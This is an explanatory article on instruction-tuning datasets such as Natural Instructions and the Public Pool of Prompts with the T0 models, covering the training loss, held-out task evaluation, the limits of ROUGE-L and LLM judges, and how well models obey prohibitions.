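# Natural Instructions, the Public Pool of Prompts and Self-Instruct: the datasets that train language models to follow instructions, and their limits

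## What instruction tuning is and how following an instruction is measured

Instruction tuning is further training for a language model that has already learned to predict text. Developers collect written instructions, pair each one with a good response, and train the model on these pairs so that it will carry out instructions it has not seen before. The best-known public collections are Natural Instructions (2021), which reuses guidelines that researchers wrote for paid annotators, the Public Pool of Prompts (2021), which puts examples from existing datasets into sentence templates, and Self-Instruct (2022), which consists mostly of instructions written by a language model. Companies that sell chatbots also use instruction tuning, with private data. It is still unclear how far this training can improve instruction following, partly because people mean at least three different things by "following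 an instruction".

### Why a base model continues a request

A base model is a language model trained only to predict text, before any fine-tuning on instructions. Its training text comes mostly from the web and is split into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and training raises the probability of the token that came next. To generate text, a program draws a token from those probabilities, appends it and repeats. This procedure does not distinguish instructions from responses, so a request is just the start of a document, and the output is a likely continuation.

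The likely continuation of an instruction is often something other than an answer. Given "Please explain the moon landing to a six-year old", GPT-3, the 175-billion-parameter base model that OpenAI released in 2020, might well continue with "Please explain climate change to a six-year old" and then the same request about the big bang. The OpenAI researcher Jan Leike gave this example to Kahn (2022), in *OpenAI says its making progress on "The Alignment Problem"*. Such a continuation is a reasonable guess because a line like that on the web could easily be one item in a list of exercises. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) recorded a French example in which GPT-3 responded to a request for a frog story with three more requests for stories. They chose the prompt to illustrate this behavior but did not select among the outputs.

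*The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* (2023) reports that untuned models also repeat the question, add background to it, or invent extra questions. Sometimes they answer it badly, which means they often have the ability to answer but don't use it by default. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, gave several base models 500 mathematics questions and had GPT-4o-mini judge whether each output was an answer or a continuation. Of these models, DeepSeek-V3-Base answered least often when given only the question. The Llama and DeepSeek models answered more often when the question was placed inside a text describing a conversation between a user and an assistant, and every model tested could solve some of the problems.

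The Qwen2.5 base models were an exception, answering every time without such framing. Liu and colleagues suspect that the models' pretraining text contained questions joined to answers. *Right Question is Already Half the Answer* (2025) cites Qwen's technical report, which lists question-answer pairs written by already tuned models as part of the pretraining mix. So the label "base" separates untuned from tuned models less clearly than it did for GPT-3, and a before-and-after comparison on a model like Qwen2.5 will probably understate the effect of instruction data.

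### One training record and the loss

Here is a training record, shortened from an example in Lou, Zhang and Yin (2023), *Large Language Model Instruction Following*:

| Field | Text |
|---|---|
| Task definition | Recognize the name of a person in the given sentence. |
| Input | Donald Trump served as the 45th president of the United States. |
| Output | Donald Trump |

A task definition describes in words what the model should do with an input. An instance is one input with its correct output, and thousands of instances can share a definition. Someone fine-tuning a model for one task alone would leave out the definition, since it is the same for every instance. According to *An Overview of Instruction Tuning Data*, including the definition distinguishes instruction tuning from ordinary fine-tuning on inputs and outputs.

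The usual way to train on such records is supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which means training a model to reproduce given responses. Write *I* for the instruction, *x* for the input, *y*₁ to *y*ₙ for the tokens of the output, and θ for the model's parameters. The loss, the number that training tries to make small, is

$$L(\theta) = -\sum_{j=1}^{n} \log p_\theta(y_j \mid I, x, y_1, \ldots, y_{j-1})$$

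Suppose each half of the name is one token, and the model gives "Donald" a probability of 0.5 and then "Trump" 0.9. With natural logarithms, the loss is 0.69 + 0.11 = 0.80. If training raises the two probabilities to 0.9 and 0.99, the loss falls to about 0.12. *From Tokens To Agents* (Barolo, 2026) explains that this is the same next-token loss as in pretraining, applied to different text. It has no separate term for following the instruction, so it falls whenever the right tokens become more probable, even if the model makes little use of the definition because the input alone gives the task away.

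The sum runs over the output only. The whole record passes through the model as one sequence, and the software multiplies each token's term by 1 if the token belongs to the response and by 0 if it does not. *How Far Can Camels Go?* (2023) writes the loss this way. The instruction still affects the result because every prediction depends on it, but the model is not trained to produce instructions. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the standard reason, which is that the model should learn to respond, and a loss on the prompt wastes part of the training signal and can lead the model to memorise prompts. *Jais and Jais-chat* (2023), which describes an Arabic-centred model, adds that skipping the prompt keeps short responses from being penalised. If the prompt were included, a two-token answer to a 98-token definition would supply only 2% of the terms.

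Computing the loss only on the response is a convention, and some papers propose alternatives. *Instruction Tuning With Loss Over Instructions* (2024) also counts the instruction's tokens, leaving out only the fixed markers of the template. *On the Effect of Instruction Tuning Loss on Generalization* (2025) gives the prompt and response adjustable weights, which the standard loss sets to 0 and 1, and argues that giving the prompt zero weight may leave the model weak on unfamiliar prompts. The direct evidence is slight. In *Improving Multilingual Math Reasoning for African Languages* (2025), the same Llama model trained on the same 30,000 synthetic examples averaged 38.7 when the loss skipped the prompt and 39.4 when it included it. With English and French left out, the gap was wider, at 29.7 against 31.8. This result shows that skipping the prompt is not always best, but it comes from one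 model in an unusual setting and is not enough to justify changing the default.

### Seen and unseen tasks

A model fine-tuned on thousands of grammar-checking examples will usually do well on new sentences. This is generalization to new instances of a known task, and machine learning had been good at it for years. In *Cross-Task Generalization via Natural Language Crowdsourcing Instructions*, the paper behind Natural Instructions, Mishra, Khashabi and colleagues (2021) asked whether a model trained on tasks such as grammar checking and question answering could follow an instruction for a task it had not been trained on, such as sorting questions by type.

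Formally, each task *t* has an instruction *I*ₜ and a set of instances (*x*, *y*). The researcher divides the tasks into two sets with no member in common, T_seen and T_unseen. Training uses triples (*I*ₜ, *x*, *y*) from tasks in T_seen. The test is whether the model *M* satisfies

$$M(I_t, x) = y \quad \text{for } t \in T_{\text{unseen}}$$

An unseen task is one with no instances in the training data. When a model is tested on the same task it was trained on, the instruction adds no information, so the model can do without it. On an unseen task, only the instruction and any worked examples it includes specify what to do.

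How hard the test is depends on where one task ends and another begins. Mishra and colleagues counted writing questions for two different reading-comprehension datasets as two tasks, so a random split can put one in training and a nearly identical one in the test. They also ran stricter versions that held out a whole category of tasks, or every task derived from one dataset. *Super-NaturalInstructions* (Wang, Mishra and colleagues, 2022), the much larger successor, removed from training every task that shared a source dataset with a test task. Even with these precautions, "unseen" only means absent from the instruction data, and a base model may have read plenty of similar material on the web during pretraining.

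### Scoring an output

The simplest way to measure whether *M*(*I*ₜ, *x*) = *y* is exact match, which gives one point if the output is identical to an accepted answer and zero otherwise. This suits labels and names, but it gives zero to "The person is Donald Trump" in the record above, so a model can lose the point over phrasing alone.

ROUGE-L gives partial credit. It finds the longest sequence of words that two texts share in the same order, with gaps allowed. Take "the trip lasted three days" as the reference answer and "the trip took three long days" as the output. The shared sequence is *the, trip, three, days*, four words. Precision is the share of the output that this covers, 4/6, and recall is the share of the reference, 4/5. ROUGE-L combines them as

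$$F = \frac{2PR}{P+R} = \frac{2 \times \frac{4}{6} \times \frac{4}{5}}{\frac{4}{6} + \frac{4}{5}} = \frac{8}{11} \approx 0.73$$

or 73 on a scale from 0 to 100. Because it needs no knowledge of the task, Wang and colleagues could use it across hundreds of very different ones, and they found that on classification tasks it ranks models much as accuracy does. It is also the scale on which an untuned GPT-3 lands in single figures in the Self-Instruct experiments of December 2022.

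The same calculation gives "the trip lasted three weeks" a score of 80, higher than the correct answer above, and gives "we were away from Monday to Wednesday" a score of 0. An output can also score well without following the instruction, which is a worse flaw in a measure of instruction following. If the instruction is to correct the grammar of "she go to school every day", a model that returns the sentence unchanged shares five of six words with the right answer and scores 83. Wang and colleagues included copying the input among their baselines, and it did well on tasks such as grammar correction and question rewriting.

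One way to measure how well a model follows instructions is to have people rate its outputs. Ouyang and colleagues had contractors grade each output from 1 to 7 and say which of several outputs they preferred. Other studies use a few named grades, such as the four-level scale in *REFINE-AF* (2025), whose top level is for a response that is "valid and satisfactory". Human rating is slow and expensive, and raters disagree. OpenAI's trained contractors agreed with each other about 73% of the time. Many studies therefore use a language model as judge, which reads the instruction, the output and sometimes a reference answer, and returns a grade.

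*How Reliable Are Automatic Evaluation Methods for Instruction-Tuned LLMs?* (Doostmohammadi, Holmström and Kuhlmann, 2024) compared these substitutes with human ratings. Three raters graded outputs for 300 instances drawn from 20 Super-NaturalInstructions tasks. The figures below are pairwise accuracies, the share of output pairs that a measure ranks as the raters did, ties included.

| Measure | All English tasks | Long-answer tasks only |
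|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 as judge, with reference answer | 0.81 | 0.58 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.75 | 0.48 |
| GPT-4 as judge, without reference answer | 0.62 | 0.50 |

Counting the words an output shared with a reference answer graded outputs better overall than GPT-4 did without seeing the reference, and every method did poorly on long answers. One task asks for a paraphrase that changes as much of a question as possible, yet GPT-4 often gave the top grade when a model merely replaced "bring" with "take". Judges have improved a great deal since, but a lenient judge is a problem for any study of instruction following because it will accept fluent outputs that ignore half the request.

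### Three things called following an instruction

A user might ask a model to translate a letter into French, keep the translation under 100 words, and leave out the closing offer of further help that chatbots often add. The model can follow any one of these instructions but not the other two.

Following an instruction in this sense means doing the named task, which here is the translation. A model fails if it does something else, as GPT-3 did when asked about the moon landing. Tests on unseen tasks mostly measure this kind of instruction following, and the case for the early datasets rested on it.

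The word limit is a constraint, a requirement on the response beyond the task itself. Ouyang and colleagues had contractors mark whether an output failed to follow the correct instruction and, separately, whether it satisfied a constraint such as "Write your answer in 2 paragraphs or less." InstructGPT, the tuned version of GPT-3, did better than GPT-3 on both measures, but it did worse when a request contained several constraints or a hard one, such as a set number of sentences. ROUGE-L is nearly useless for checking constraints, and from 2023 on researchers wrote short programs that check them directly.

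Leaving out the friendly offer differs from the other constraints because it requires the model to depart from a habit. Almost any output would satisfy "do not offer further help", but training has made an output that violates it the most likely. The SFT loss raises the probability of whatever the training responses have in common, so if nearly all of them end with an offer of help, each new batch of similar data should strengthen the habit. More data could then improve translation and make this failure worse. To detect the failure, a test needs cases where following the instruction and following the habit would produce different outputs. Otherwise, a model that only follows its habits would get a perfect score.

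Early evidence of this kind is thin. Ouyang and colleagues told their models to reply "I have no comment" when unsure of an answer, and InstructGPT tended more than GPT-3 to give true but uninformative answers rather than confident false ones. *IHEval* (2025) provides a closer measurement by testing models on conflicting instructions. Models scored 85.9 for keeping formatting rules placed next to the user's question, and 79.6 when the rules were at the start of the conversation with one harmless exchange in between. The score fell to 68.9 and then 59.5 as earlier responses and earlier user requests conflicted with the rules. The experimenter can add these conflicts to the conversation or remove them, but a habit from training is harder to isolate because it is present in every condition.

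## 2021: Natural Instructions, built from the guidelines given to crowdworkers

Researchers who build language datasets often pay crowdworkers, people who do short tasks online, to write questions or label sentences. Crowdworkers know nothing about the project, so the researchers write guidelines that explain the task, give examples and warn against common mistakes. A model trained on the finished dataset normally gets only the inputs and outputs, not the guidelines. Mishra and colleagues thought the guidelines might also work as instructions for a model, and in 2021 they used them to build Natural Instructions.

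Two teams had tried related ideas a year earlier, with poor results. In *Learning from Task Descriptions*, Weller, Lourie and colleagues (2020) trained models to answer questions such as "Can I hike to a waterfall at this national park?", using about 20 passages for each question. Their best model scored 12%, compared with an estimated 42% for people. In *The Turking Test*, Efrat and Levy (2020) gave GPT-2, a base model with 1.5 billion parameters, the crowdworker guidelines from three datasets. At most 4.2% of its outputs for each dataset followed the guidelines.

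### From guidelines to 61 tasks

Mishra and colleagues started from nine existing datasets, mostly for question answering, and asked the datasets' creators for the original guidelines and the workers' raw responses. Some guidelines covered many steps, with 7 for QASC, a dataset of science questions, and 19 for MC-TACO, which is about time. The team split these into the smallest tasks that could stand alone. For Quoref, a reading-comprehension dataset, workers had written a question about a paragraph and then answered it, so the team made one task for writing questions and another for answering them. This gave 61 tasks: 16 for answering questions, 13 for writing them, 12 for classification, 10 for making small changes to a text, 8 for writing wrong answers and 2 for what the team called verification.

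The team then sorted the text of each guideline by hand into a fixed set of fields, which they called a schema. Here is one MC-TACO task in the schema, with most of the wording shortened:

| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| Title | Writing questions about "event duration" |
| Prompt | Ask a question on "event duration" based on the provided sentence. |
| Definition | Write a question about how long an event in the sentence lasts. Brushing teeth, for example, takes a few minutes. |
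| Emphasis and caution | A question may have more than one correct answer. |
| Things to avoid | Do not ask a question if the text states the answer. |
| Positive example | For "Jack played basketball after school", write "How long did Jack play basketball?" |
| Reason | The question is about the duration of an event. |
| Negative example | For "He spent two hours on his homework", do not write "How long did he do his homework?" |
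| Reason | The text already gives the answer. |
| Suggestion | (How to repair the negative example; empty for this task) |
| One instance | Input: At breakfast he seemed lost in thought and ignored his food. Output: How long was he lost in thoughts? |

To fill in these fields, the team fixed typos and ambiguities, cut repetition, and wrote negative examples and reasons where the guidelines lacked them. An annotator then revised the result in consultation with the dataset's creators, over three rounds on average. Each task took 5 to 34 hours. Extracting the instances usually took longest, because each dataset stored the workers' intermediate responses in its own format. The total came to 193,000 instances, with a cap of 6,500 per task. As a check, independent annotators followed the instructions on 240 instances from 12 tasks, and more than 96% of their responses were correct.

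The instructions are therefore less natural than the name suggests, and the editing seems to matter. In *NATURAL-INSTRUCTIONS*, the preprint of the same paper, Mishra, Khashabi and colleagues (2021) compared GPT-3's performance on the raw guidelines and on the edited fields for one task from each of four datasets. With the edited fields, its ROUGE-L score rose from 5 to 43 on MC-TACO and from 4 to 51 on QASC, with smaller gains on the other two. The raw guidelines averaged about 2,500 tokens and the edited versions 950. Length may not be the cause, since the edited versions also covered only one step each and left out the negative examples, which greatly lower GPT-3's scores. Still, the result suggests that Efrat and Levy's scores were low partly because they used guidelines almost unedited, and not only because their model was small.

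### Training on some tasks and testing on others

The main experiment used BART-base, a 140-million-parameter model that reads a whole input before it writes an output. Mishra and colleagues fine-tuned it on 49 tasks and tested it on the other 12, two from each category. One version received only the input, while another received the schema's fields as plain text, followed by the input. For comparison, the team gave GPT-3 the same full instructions without training it on any of the tasks.

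BART scored 13 without instructions and 32 with them, and GPT-3 scored 24. The team also trained a separate BART model on each test task's own data, and those models averaged about 66, so instructions closed roughly a third of the gap. Instructions may have added 16 points instead of 19, because BART's scores without them in the six categories average 15.5, although the paper gives 13. All the other averages in the same table match their categories.

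Some of this gain comes from the instructions identifying the task. A passage followed by a question could call for an answer, a wrong answer or a label for the type of question, and a model without instructions has to guess which. This probably also explains why scores on unseen tasks kept improving as the number of training tasks grew when the model was given instructions, but showed no real difference when it wasn't. That result was a good reason to build larger collections, such as the 1,616-task Super-NaturalInstructions of 2022.

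The table sets the random split beside the stricter ones, with all scores in ROUGE-L.

| Left out of training and used as the test | BART, no instructions | BART, full instructions | GPT-3, full instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 random tasks | 13 | 32 | 24 |
| QASC question writing only | 20 | 56 | 33 |
| Every QASC task | 37 | 51 | 22 |
| Every question-writing task | 6 | 17 | 33 |

Instructions helped BART in every split, but its scores also depended heavily on how much related training data it had. When only QASC question writing was held out of training, BART had trained on 12 other question-writing tasks and scored 56. When all 13 were held out, it scored 17, about half of GPT-3's score. The test tasks differ between splits, so the scores are only roughly comparable, but GPT-3 scored 33 on both tests, which suggests that the second was not much harder.

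The random split contains a similar case. The dataset has only two verification tasks, one asking for the words that two sentences share and the other for the words in a question that are essential to answering it. Both ended up in the test set, so BART had trained on no verification tasks, and it scored 7 with full instructions and 7 with none. Mishra and colleagues suggested that these tasks are inherently harder, partly because they are unlike the others. Their difference from the other tasks looks like the better explanation. In a follow-up, *Reframing Instructional Prompts to GPTk's Language*, Mishra, Khashabi and colleagues (2021) trained BART on 5,000 examples of each of the same 12 test tasks, and it averaged 82 on verification. So BART could learn these tasks from examples but could not work out what to do from an instruction. Natural Instructions gives good evidence that a tuned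 model can use an instruction to pick out a variant of something it has trained on, and much weaker evidence that it can do a new kind of task from a description. Later experiments in which removing most of the definition reduced accuracy only slightly fit this reading.

### Which parts of an instruction helped

Every task uses the same fields, so the team could train BART with only some of them. The first row below has no instruction, the second has only the one-sentence prompt, and the middle rows add one or two fields to that prompt.

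| Given to BART | Classification | Text modification | Writing questions | Answering | Wrong answers | Verification | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input only | 0 | 33 | 26 | 6 | 21 | 7 | 13 |
| Prompt | 7 | 34 | 27 | 22 | 22 | 9 | 20 |
| + definition | 50 | 36 | 35 | 24 | 25 | 7 | 30 |
| + things to avoid | 4 | 58 | 33 | 24 | 24 | 9 | 25 |
| + emphasis and caution | 16 | 49 | 38 | 23 | 26 | 3 | 26 |
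| + positive examples | 14 | 17 | 53 | 22 | 25 | 7 | 23 |
| + definition and positive examples | 56 | 37 | 51 | 23 | 25 | 6 | 33 |
| Full instruction | 52 | 35 | 46 | 25 | 25 | 7 | 32 |

The definition helped most on average, almost entirely because it raised classification from 7 to 50. The two test tasks, detecting inappropriate content in a passage and identifying bad questions, both appear to be two-way choices, so guessing would score about 50 on a balanced set. A definition for a classification task usually lists the permitted labels, and a model that does not know them will score close to zero under ROUGE-L however well it understands the passage. BART may therefore have learned from the definition which labels it could use, but little about how to choose between them. With 5,000 examples per task, BART reached 91 in the follow-up.

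Positive examples nearly doubled the score for writing questions, but here too the metric makes the gain hard to interpret. In the breakfast instance above, the reference is "How long was he lost in thoughts?" A good alternative, "How long did he ignore his food?", shares three of its seven words with the reference, in the same order, and scores 43, while the senseless "How long was he in breakfast?" scores 77. Examples show a model how the expected questions begin, and matching that opening is enough to produce a good deal of overlap. In a sample of BART's errors on QASC question writing, 47% were nonsensical or vague questions, such as "How many substances are there in volume?"

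When the task is to write a wrong answer, the scores are almost useless for judging whether instructions help. BART scored 21 without instructions and 25 with all of them, but even the version with 5,000 examples per task reached only 26. Most questions have many wrong answers, so a model is unlikely to produce the same one as the crowdworker.

### Negative examples

BART did slightly better when the team removed the negative examples from the full instruction, scoring 35 instead of 32 on the random split. The difference was two points or less on the stricter splits where they reported it. It was much larger for GPT-3, which scored 44 without negative examples and 24 with them. But people who rated the instruction fields thought negative examples were useful for writing questions and for verification.

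A likely reason is that a negative example looks almost the same as a positive one. Both consist of an input followed by an output, and only a heading and a reason mark the bad output as something to avoid. A model that mostly continues patterns can pick up the wrong one. BART had seen this format throughout its training, which may be why it lost less. In the follow-up study, GPT-3's category scores for prompts with the original instructions and up to five positive examples also average 44. It scored 44 on classification and 32 on verification, compared with 8 and 11 with the full instruction. GPT-3 could evidently do more in those categories than the first experiment suggested.

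This undercuts the paper's claim that a tuned BART outperforms GPT-3, a model over a thousand times its size. BART does better when the prompt includes negative examples, but without them GPT-3 leads by 44 to 35. The comparison was also uneven. Mishra and colleagues limited GPT-3's outputs to 16 tokens, and they used the davinci-instruct version, which OpenAI had already adapted to instructions, so GPT-3's scores are not those of a base model.

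Larger models cope better with negative examples. Wang and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter model on Super-NaturalInstructions, and it scored 54.3 with or without two negative examples per task. In *LLMs can implicitly learn from mistakes in-context* (2025), Alazraki, Mozes and colleagues tested seven models on mathematics and found that showing a wrong answer next to the right answer to the same question improved results on average. On a set of grade-school problems, Llama 3 70B rose from 91.8 to 93.3, but the smaller Command R fell from 63.1 to 60.5. Pairing the two answers probably helps because the model can compare them directly, whereas the negative examples in Natural Instructions often had different inputs from the positive ones.

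Developers can also train against bad outputs instead of including them in the prompt. Hamdan and Yuret (2025), in *How much do LLMs learn from negative examples?*, found that during one phase of training, a method using wrong answers as a training signal gained more accuracy per example than supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on right answers alone. SFT also reduced the probability of plausible wrong answers only slightly, as one would expect, since its loss has no term for any particular wrong answer.

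### Whether the models obeyed prohibitions

The strongest apparent evidence that BART learned to obey prohibitions comes from text modification, where the "things to avoid" field raised the score from 34 to 58. One such task gives a sentence about two people, with a blank that refers to one of them, and asks for a small change that makes the blank refer to the other. In one instance, the correct change replaces "chaotic" with "efficient" in a description of someone's schedule. The task's "things to avoid" field forbids changing more than a word or two.

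But the correct output in this instance shares 13 of its 14 words with the input, so a model that returns the input unchanged scores 93 despite failing the task. The prohibition encourages copying, so BART could have gained those 24 points without finding the right word. The gain also disappears with the full instruction, on which BART scored 35 even though it contains the same prohibition. Perhaps the other fields weakened the prohibition's effect, but with only two test tasks in the category it is hard to tell.

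Counting violations would be a better test, and Efrat and Levy had done so in 2020. The guidelines for NewsQA, a dataset of questions about news stories, forbid "why" questions and some "how" questions, but 49% of GPT-2's outputs contained at least one forbidden question. Efrat and Levy had argued that instructions have an advantage over examples because people can use them to state outright what they don't want, but GPT-2 did not benefit from this. In the follow-up on rewording, Mishra and colleagues advised people to avoid the problem by turning prohibitions into requests, such as replacing a ban on unanswerable questions with a request for answerable ones. Failures to follow an instruction containing a negation made up 11% of the errors that their rewording fixed.

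More recent models obey simple prohibitions most of the time. In *Don't Say It!*, Candussio, Padovani and colleagues (2026) had two small open models play Taboo in Italian. In this game, the player describes a word without using a list of related words. Gemma 3, with 4 billion parameters, happened to avoid the listed words in 34% of its descriptions when the prompt left out the list, compared with 91% when the prompt included it. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b complied in 97% of cases when it could reason before answering and in 72% when it could not.

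Compliance depends heavily on how much the model was inclined to produce the forbidden thing anyway. Rana (2026), in *Semantic Gravity Wells*, asked Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct 2,500 questions with one-word answers and forbade the expected word, as in asking for the capital of France without "Paris". Let *P*₀ be the probability that the model gives that word when there is no prohibition. The chance of a violation was roughly

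$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{\,2.95 - 2.76 P_0}}$$

which is 5% when *P*₀ is 0 and 45% when it is 1. The test is harsh, because the model must still answer in one word and sometimes has no good alternative. But a similar pattern appears in programming, where *Compact Constraint Encoding for LLM Code Generation* (2026) reports over 99% compliance with constraints that match a model's usual way of writing code and a drop of about 9 points for those that conflict with it.

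Natural Instructions has no measurement like *P*₀. One of its rules forbids asking a question that the text already answers. Without the rule, BART might almost never have asked such a question, or it might have done so half the time. The rule would be a real test of whether the model obeys only in the second case, and an average ROUGE-L score doesn't show which case applies.

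## 2021 to 2022: The Public Pool of Prompts and the T0 models

Each task in Natural Instructions took hours to write. It is much quicker to write a one-sentence template for an existing dataset and have a program fill in its slots from every record. In 2021, volunteers in BigScience, a year-long open research project started by Thomas Wolf of the AI company Hugging Face, did this for 177 English datasets. They named the collection the Public Pool of Prompts, or P3, and used part of it to train a family of models called T0. Other researchers later merged P3 into larger collections.

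### From a dataset record to a prompt

*PromptSource* (Nayak, Sharma and colleagues, 2022) describes the tool that the volunteers built for this work. A contributor picks a dataset, reads some of its records and writes a template in Jinja, a language originally designed for generating web pages. Double curly brackets around the name of a dataset field mark the slot where that field's value goes. Each template has two parts: an input template, which produces the text given to the model, and a target template, which produces the correct output. The tool shows the result for a sample record beside the editor, and other volunteers review each template before it joins the pool.

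RTE is a dataset for natural language inference, the task of judging whether one statement follows from another. Each record has a premise, a hypothesis and a label, which is 0 if the hypothesis follows and 1 if it does not. In one record the premise is "No Weapons of Mass Destruction Found in Iraq Yet.", the hypothesis is "Weapons of Mass Destruction Found in Iraq." and the label is 1. Here are two of P3's templates for RTE, with what they produce from this record:

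| | "Infer" template | "True or False" template |
|---|---|---|
| Input template | Suppose {{premise}} Can we infer that "{{hypothesis}}"? Yes or no? | {{premise}} Question: {{hypothesis}} True or False? |
| Answer choices | Yes, No | True, False |
| Target template | {{answer_choices[label]}} | {{answer_choices[label]}} |
| Finished input | Suppose No Weapons of Mass Destruction Found in Iraq Yet. Can we infer that "Weapons of Mass Destruction Found in Iraq."? Yes or no? | No Weapons of Mass Destruction Found in Iraq Yet. Question: Weapons of Mass Destruction Found in Iraq. True or False? |
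| Finished output | No | False |

The target template uses the label to look up an answer in the list of choices, counting from zero, so label 1 gives "No" or "False". The two templates differ slightly in meaning. If the premise were "The minister flew to Oslo" and the hypothesis were "The minister met the king", the label would again be 1, because the hypothesis does not follow from the premise. "No" would correctly answer the question about inference, but "False" would be wrong, since the minister may well have met the king.

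BigScience put out an open call for prompts, and 36 people from 24 institutions in 8 countries contributed. P3 then had 2,073 prompts, about 11.7 per dataset, according to *Multitask Prompted Training Enables Zero-Shot Task Generalization* (Webson, Raffel and colleagues, 2021). The main rule was that a fluent English speaker with no experience of the task should be able to understand the prompt. BigScience also told contributors to put only the answer in the target, without phrases like "The answer is", and encouraged them to vary their wording.

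The prompts in the Public Pool of Prompts vary widely in style. One prompt for spotting duplicate questions on the website Quora is written as if by an administrator who wants to know whether to merge two posts. Another puts a trivia question under the heading "FINAL EXAM". Some prompts are hardly instructions. One summarization prompt gives an article followed by "This boils down to the simple idea that", which even a base model could simply continue.

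Contributors could also reverse a task. One template for SAMSum, a dataset of chat conversations with summaries, provides the summary and asks for a matching conversation. A template for TriviaQA provides an answer and asks the model to guess the question. Reversal creates a new task without new annotation, and it can force a model to use the instruction. For example, one template for ARC, a set of school science questions, asks for all the wrong options. The question and options are unchanged, so the model can learn only from the instruction that it should list the wrong ones. Webson and colleagues trained on reversed prompts but left them out of their tests, because the usual scores and comparisons for each dataset assume the original task.

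### T0 on tasks it had not trained on

T0 started from T5, a model trained first to fill in missing stretches of text and then to predict text from left to right. Webson and colleagues fine-tuned the 11-billion-parameter version on 39 datasets. They kept four kinds of task out of training: natural language inference, working out what a pronoun refers to, choosing the best ending for a text, and judging whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. They held out inference partly because most people can do it without being taught.

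The table gives the median accuracy over all prompts for each of the 11 held-out datasets. The "guessing" column gives the accuracy of random choice. The columns for one prompt and 5.7 prompts show versions of T0 trained on fewer prompts per dataset, and the last column shows a 3-billion-parameter T0.

| Dataset | Guessing | Untuned T5 | 1 prompt | 5.7 prompts | T0 (8.03 prompts) | T0, 3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
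| RTE (inference) | 50 | 51.8 | 79.2 | 74.9 | 81.2 | 64.1 |
| CB (inference) | 33 | 33.9 | 50.9 | 64.3 | 78.6 | 50.0 |
| ANLI round 1 (inference) | 33 | 32.9 | 40.1 | 43.2 | 44.7 | 33.7 |
| ANLI round 2 | 33 | 32.9 | 38.2 | 38.6 | 39.4 | 33.4 |
| ANLI round 3 | 33 | 33.8 | 39.3 | 38.6 | 42.4 | 33.3 |
| WSC (pronouns) | 50 | 57.7 | 56.3 | 63.5 | 64.4 | 64.4 |
| Winogrande (pronouns) | 50 | 50.7 | 57.2 | 58.8 | 60.5 | 50.5 |
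| COPA (endings) | 50 | 55.0 | 87.5 | 91.7 | 90.8 | 74.9 |
| StoryCloze (endings) | 50 | 48.9 | 93.0 | 95.9 | 94.7 | 85.1 |
| HellaSwag (endings) | 25 | 27.7 | 33.3 | 35.2 | 33.7 | 27.5 |
| WiC (word meaning) | 50 | 50.2 | 54.9 | 54.9 | 57.2 | 50.4 |
| Average | 42 | 43.2 | 57.3 | 60.0 | 62.5 | 51.6 |

T0 matched or beat GPT-3, a model 16 times its size, on 9 of the 11 datasets, all except Winogrande and HellaSwag. On RTE, T0 scored 81.2 and GPT-3 scored 63.5. But the nine include WiC and the second round of ANLI, where T0 scored only 6 or 7 points above guessing, so beating GPT-3 there does not mean that T0 could do the task well.

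The novelty of the held-out tasks is also debatable. T0 was trained on paraphrase identification, which involves judging whether two sentences mean the same thing, and so whether each follows from the other. Webson and colleagues argue that one-way inference is different enough to count as a new task, and cite a study in which training on paraphrases first made a model worse at RTE. The 14 tasks they took from BIG-bench, a large set of difficult tests from many contributors, are less like the training data. T0 beat untuned T5 on all of them, but by very different margins. It scored 65 to T5's 38 on checking claims against evidence, but only 51.8 to T5's 50.0 on judging syllogisms.

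### Choosing an answer by its probability

T0 did not have to write any of the answers behind the scores in the table. For each question, a program computed how probable the model considered each permitted answer and counted the most probable one as the model's choice. If an option *c* consists of tokens *c*₁ to *c*ₙ and *x* is the prompt, its score is

$$\text{score}(c) = \sum_{k=1}^{n} \log p(c_k \mid x, c_1, \ldots, c_{k-1})$$

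Suppose a model given the record about Iraq assigns a probability of 0.02 to "No" and 0.01 to "Yes", and divides the other 0.97 among continuations such as another headline. The program picks "No" and marks the model correct. If the same model wrote freely, it would say "No" about once in 50 attempts. High accuracy under this method shows that the prompt raises the probability of the right option relative to the others, but a model can achieve that without answering the question when asked. In later tests that let T0 write freely, some of its answers were in the wrong format.

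The method can also underrate a model. Wei, Bosma and colleagues (2021), in *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners*, point out that a model may spread its probability over many ways of saying yes, which leaves less for the exact word "yes". They built their model, FLAN, in much the same way as T0, and ended each classification prompt with a list of the permitted answers to show which words to use.

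Length matters too, because every extra token multiplies an option's probability by a number below 1. An ending of ten tokens with a probability of 0.5 each has a total probability of about 0.001, lower than the 0.0024 for an ending of five tokens at 0.3 each. Dividing each ending's log probability by its number of tokens reverses the ranking. Orlanski (2022) describes this correction in *Evaluating Prompts Across Multiple Choice Tasks In a Zero-Shot Setting*, but Webson and colleagues did not apply it, even though the options in COPA and HellaSwag are phrases of varying length.

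### More wordings and more datasets

A model that understands a request should respond the same way however the user phrases it. To test this, Webson and colleagues measured how much a model's accuracy varied across all the test prompts for a dataset. They used the interquartile range, the width of the band containing the middle half of the scores. A small range means that wording makes little difference.

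One version of T0 was trained on a single prompt per dataset, chosen at random, and another on every prompt that posed the original task, an average of 5.7 per dataset. Using more prompts raised the median on 8 of the 11 datasets and narrowed the range on 7. The main T0 was also trained on the reversed prompts, which brought the average to 8.03. The T0 paper reports that this raised the median on 9 datasets and narrowed the range on 8, but its full results show the median rising on only 8.

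Training on one prompt per dataset raised T5's average score from 43.2, hardly better than guessing, to 57.3. Adding the other seven or so prompts raised it by another 5 points, but nearly half of that gain came from CB, which has only 56 test examples. Some of the rest may come from the new tasks that reversal creates rather than from new wording. So most of T0's improvement came from training on many tasks written as prompts, and varied wording added a modest amount. Wei and colleagues found even less benefit from extra prompts. They trained FLAN on 1, 4 or 10 templates per dataset, and the number had almost no effect, whereas adding more datasets of each kind helped considerably.

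A narrow range is also easy to misread, because the range is informative only for a model that can do the task with at least some wordings. Webson and colleagues gave GPT-3 the ten RTE prompts they had used for T0. It scored 58.8 on the prompt its developers had used, while its scores on the other nine had a median of 53 and a range of only 1.3 points. GPT-3 was consistent across those nine because it was close to guessing on all of them.

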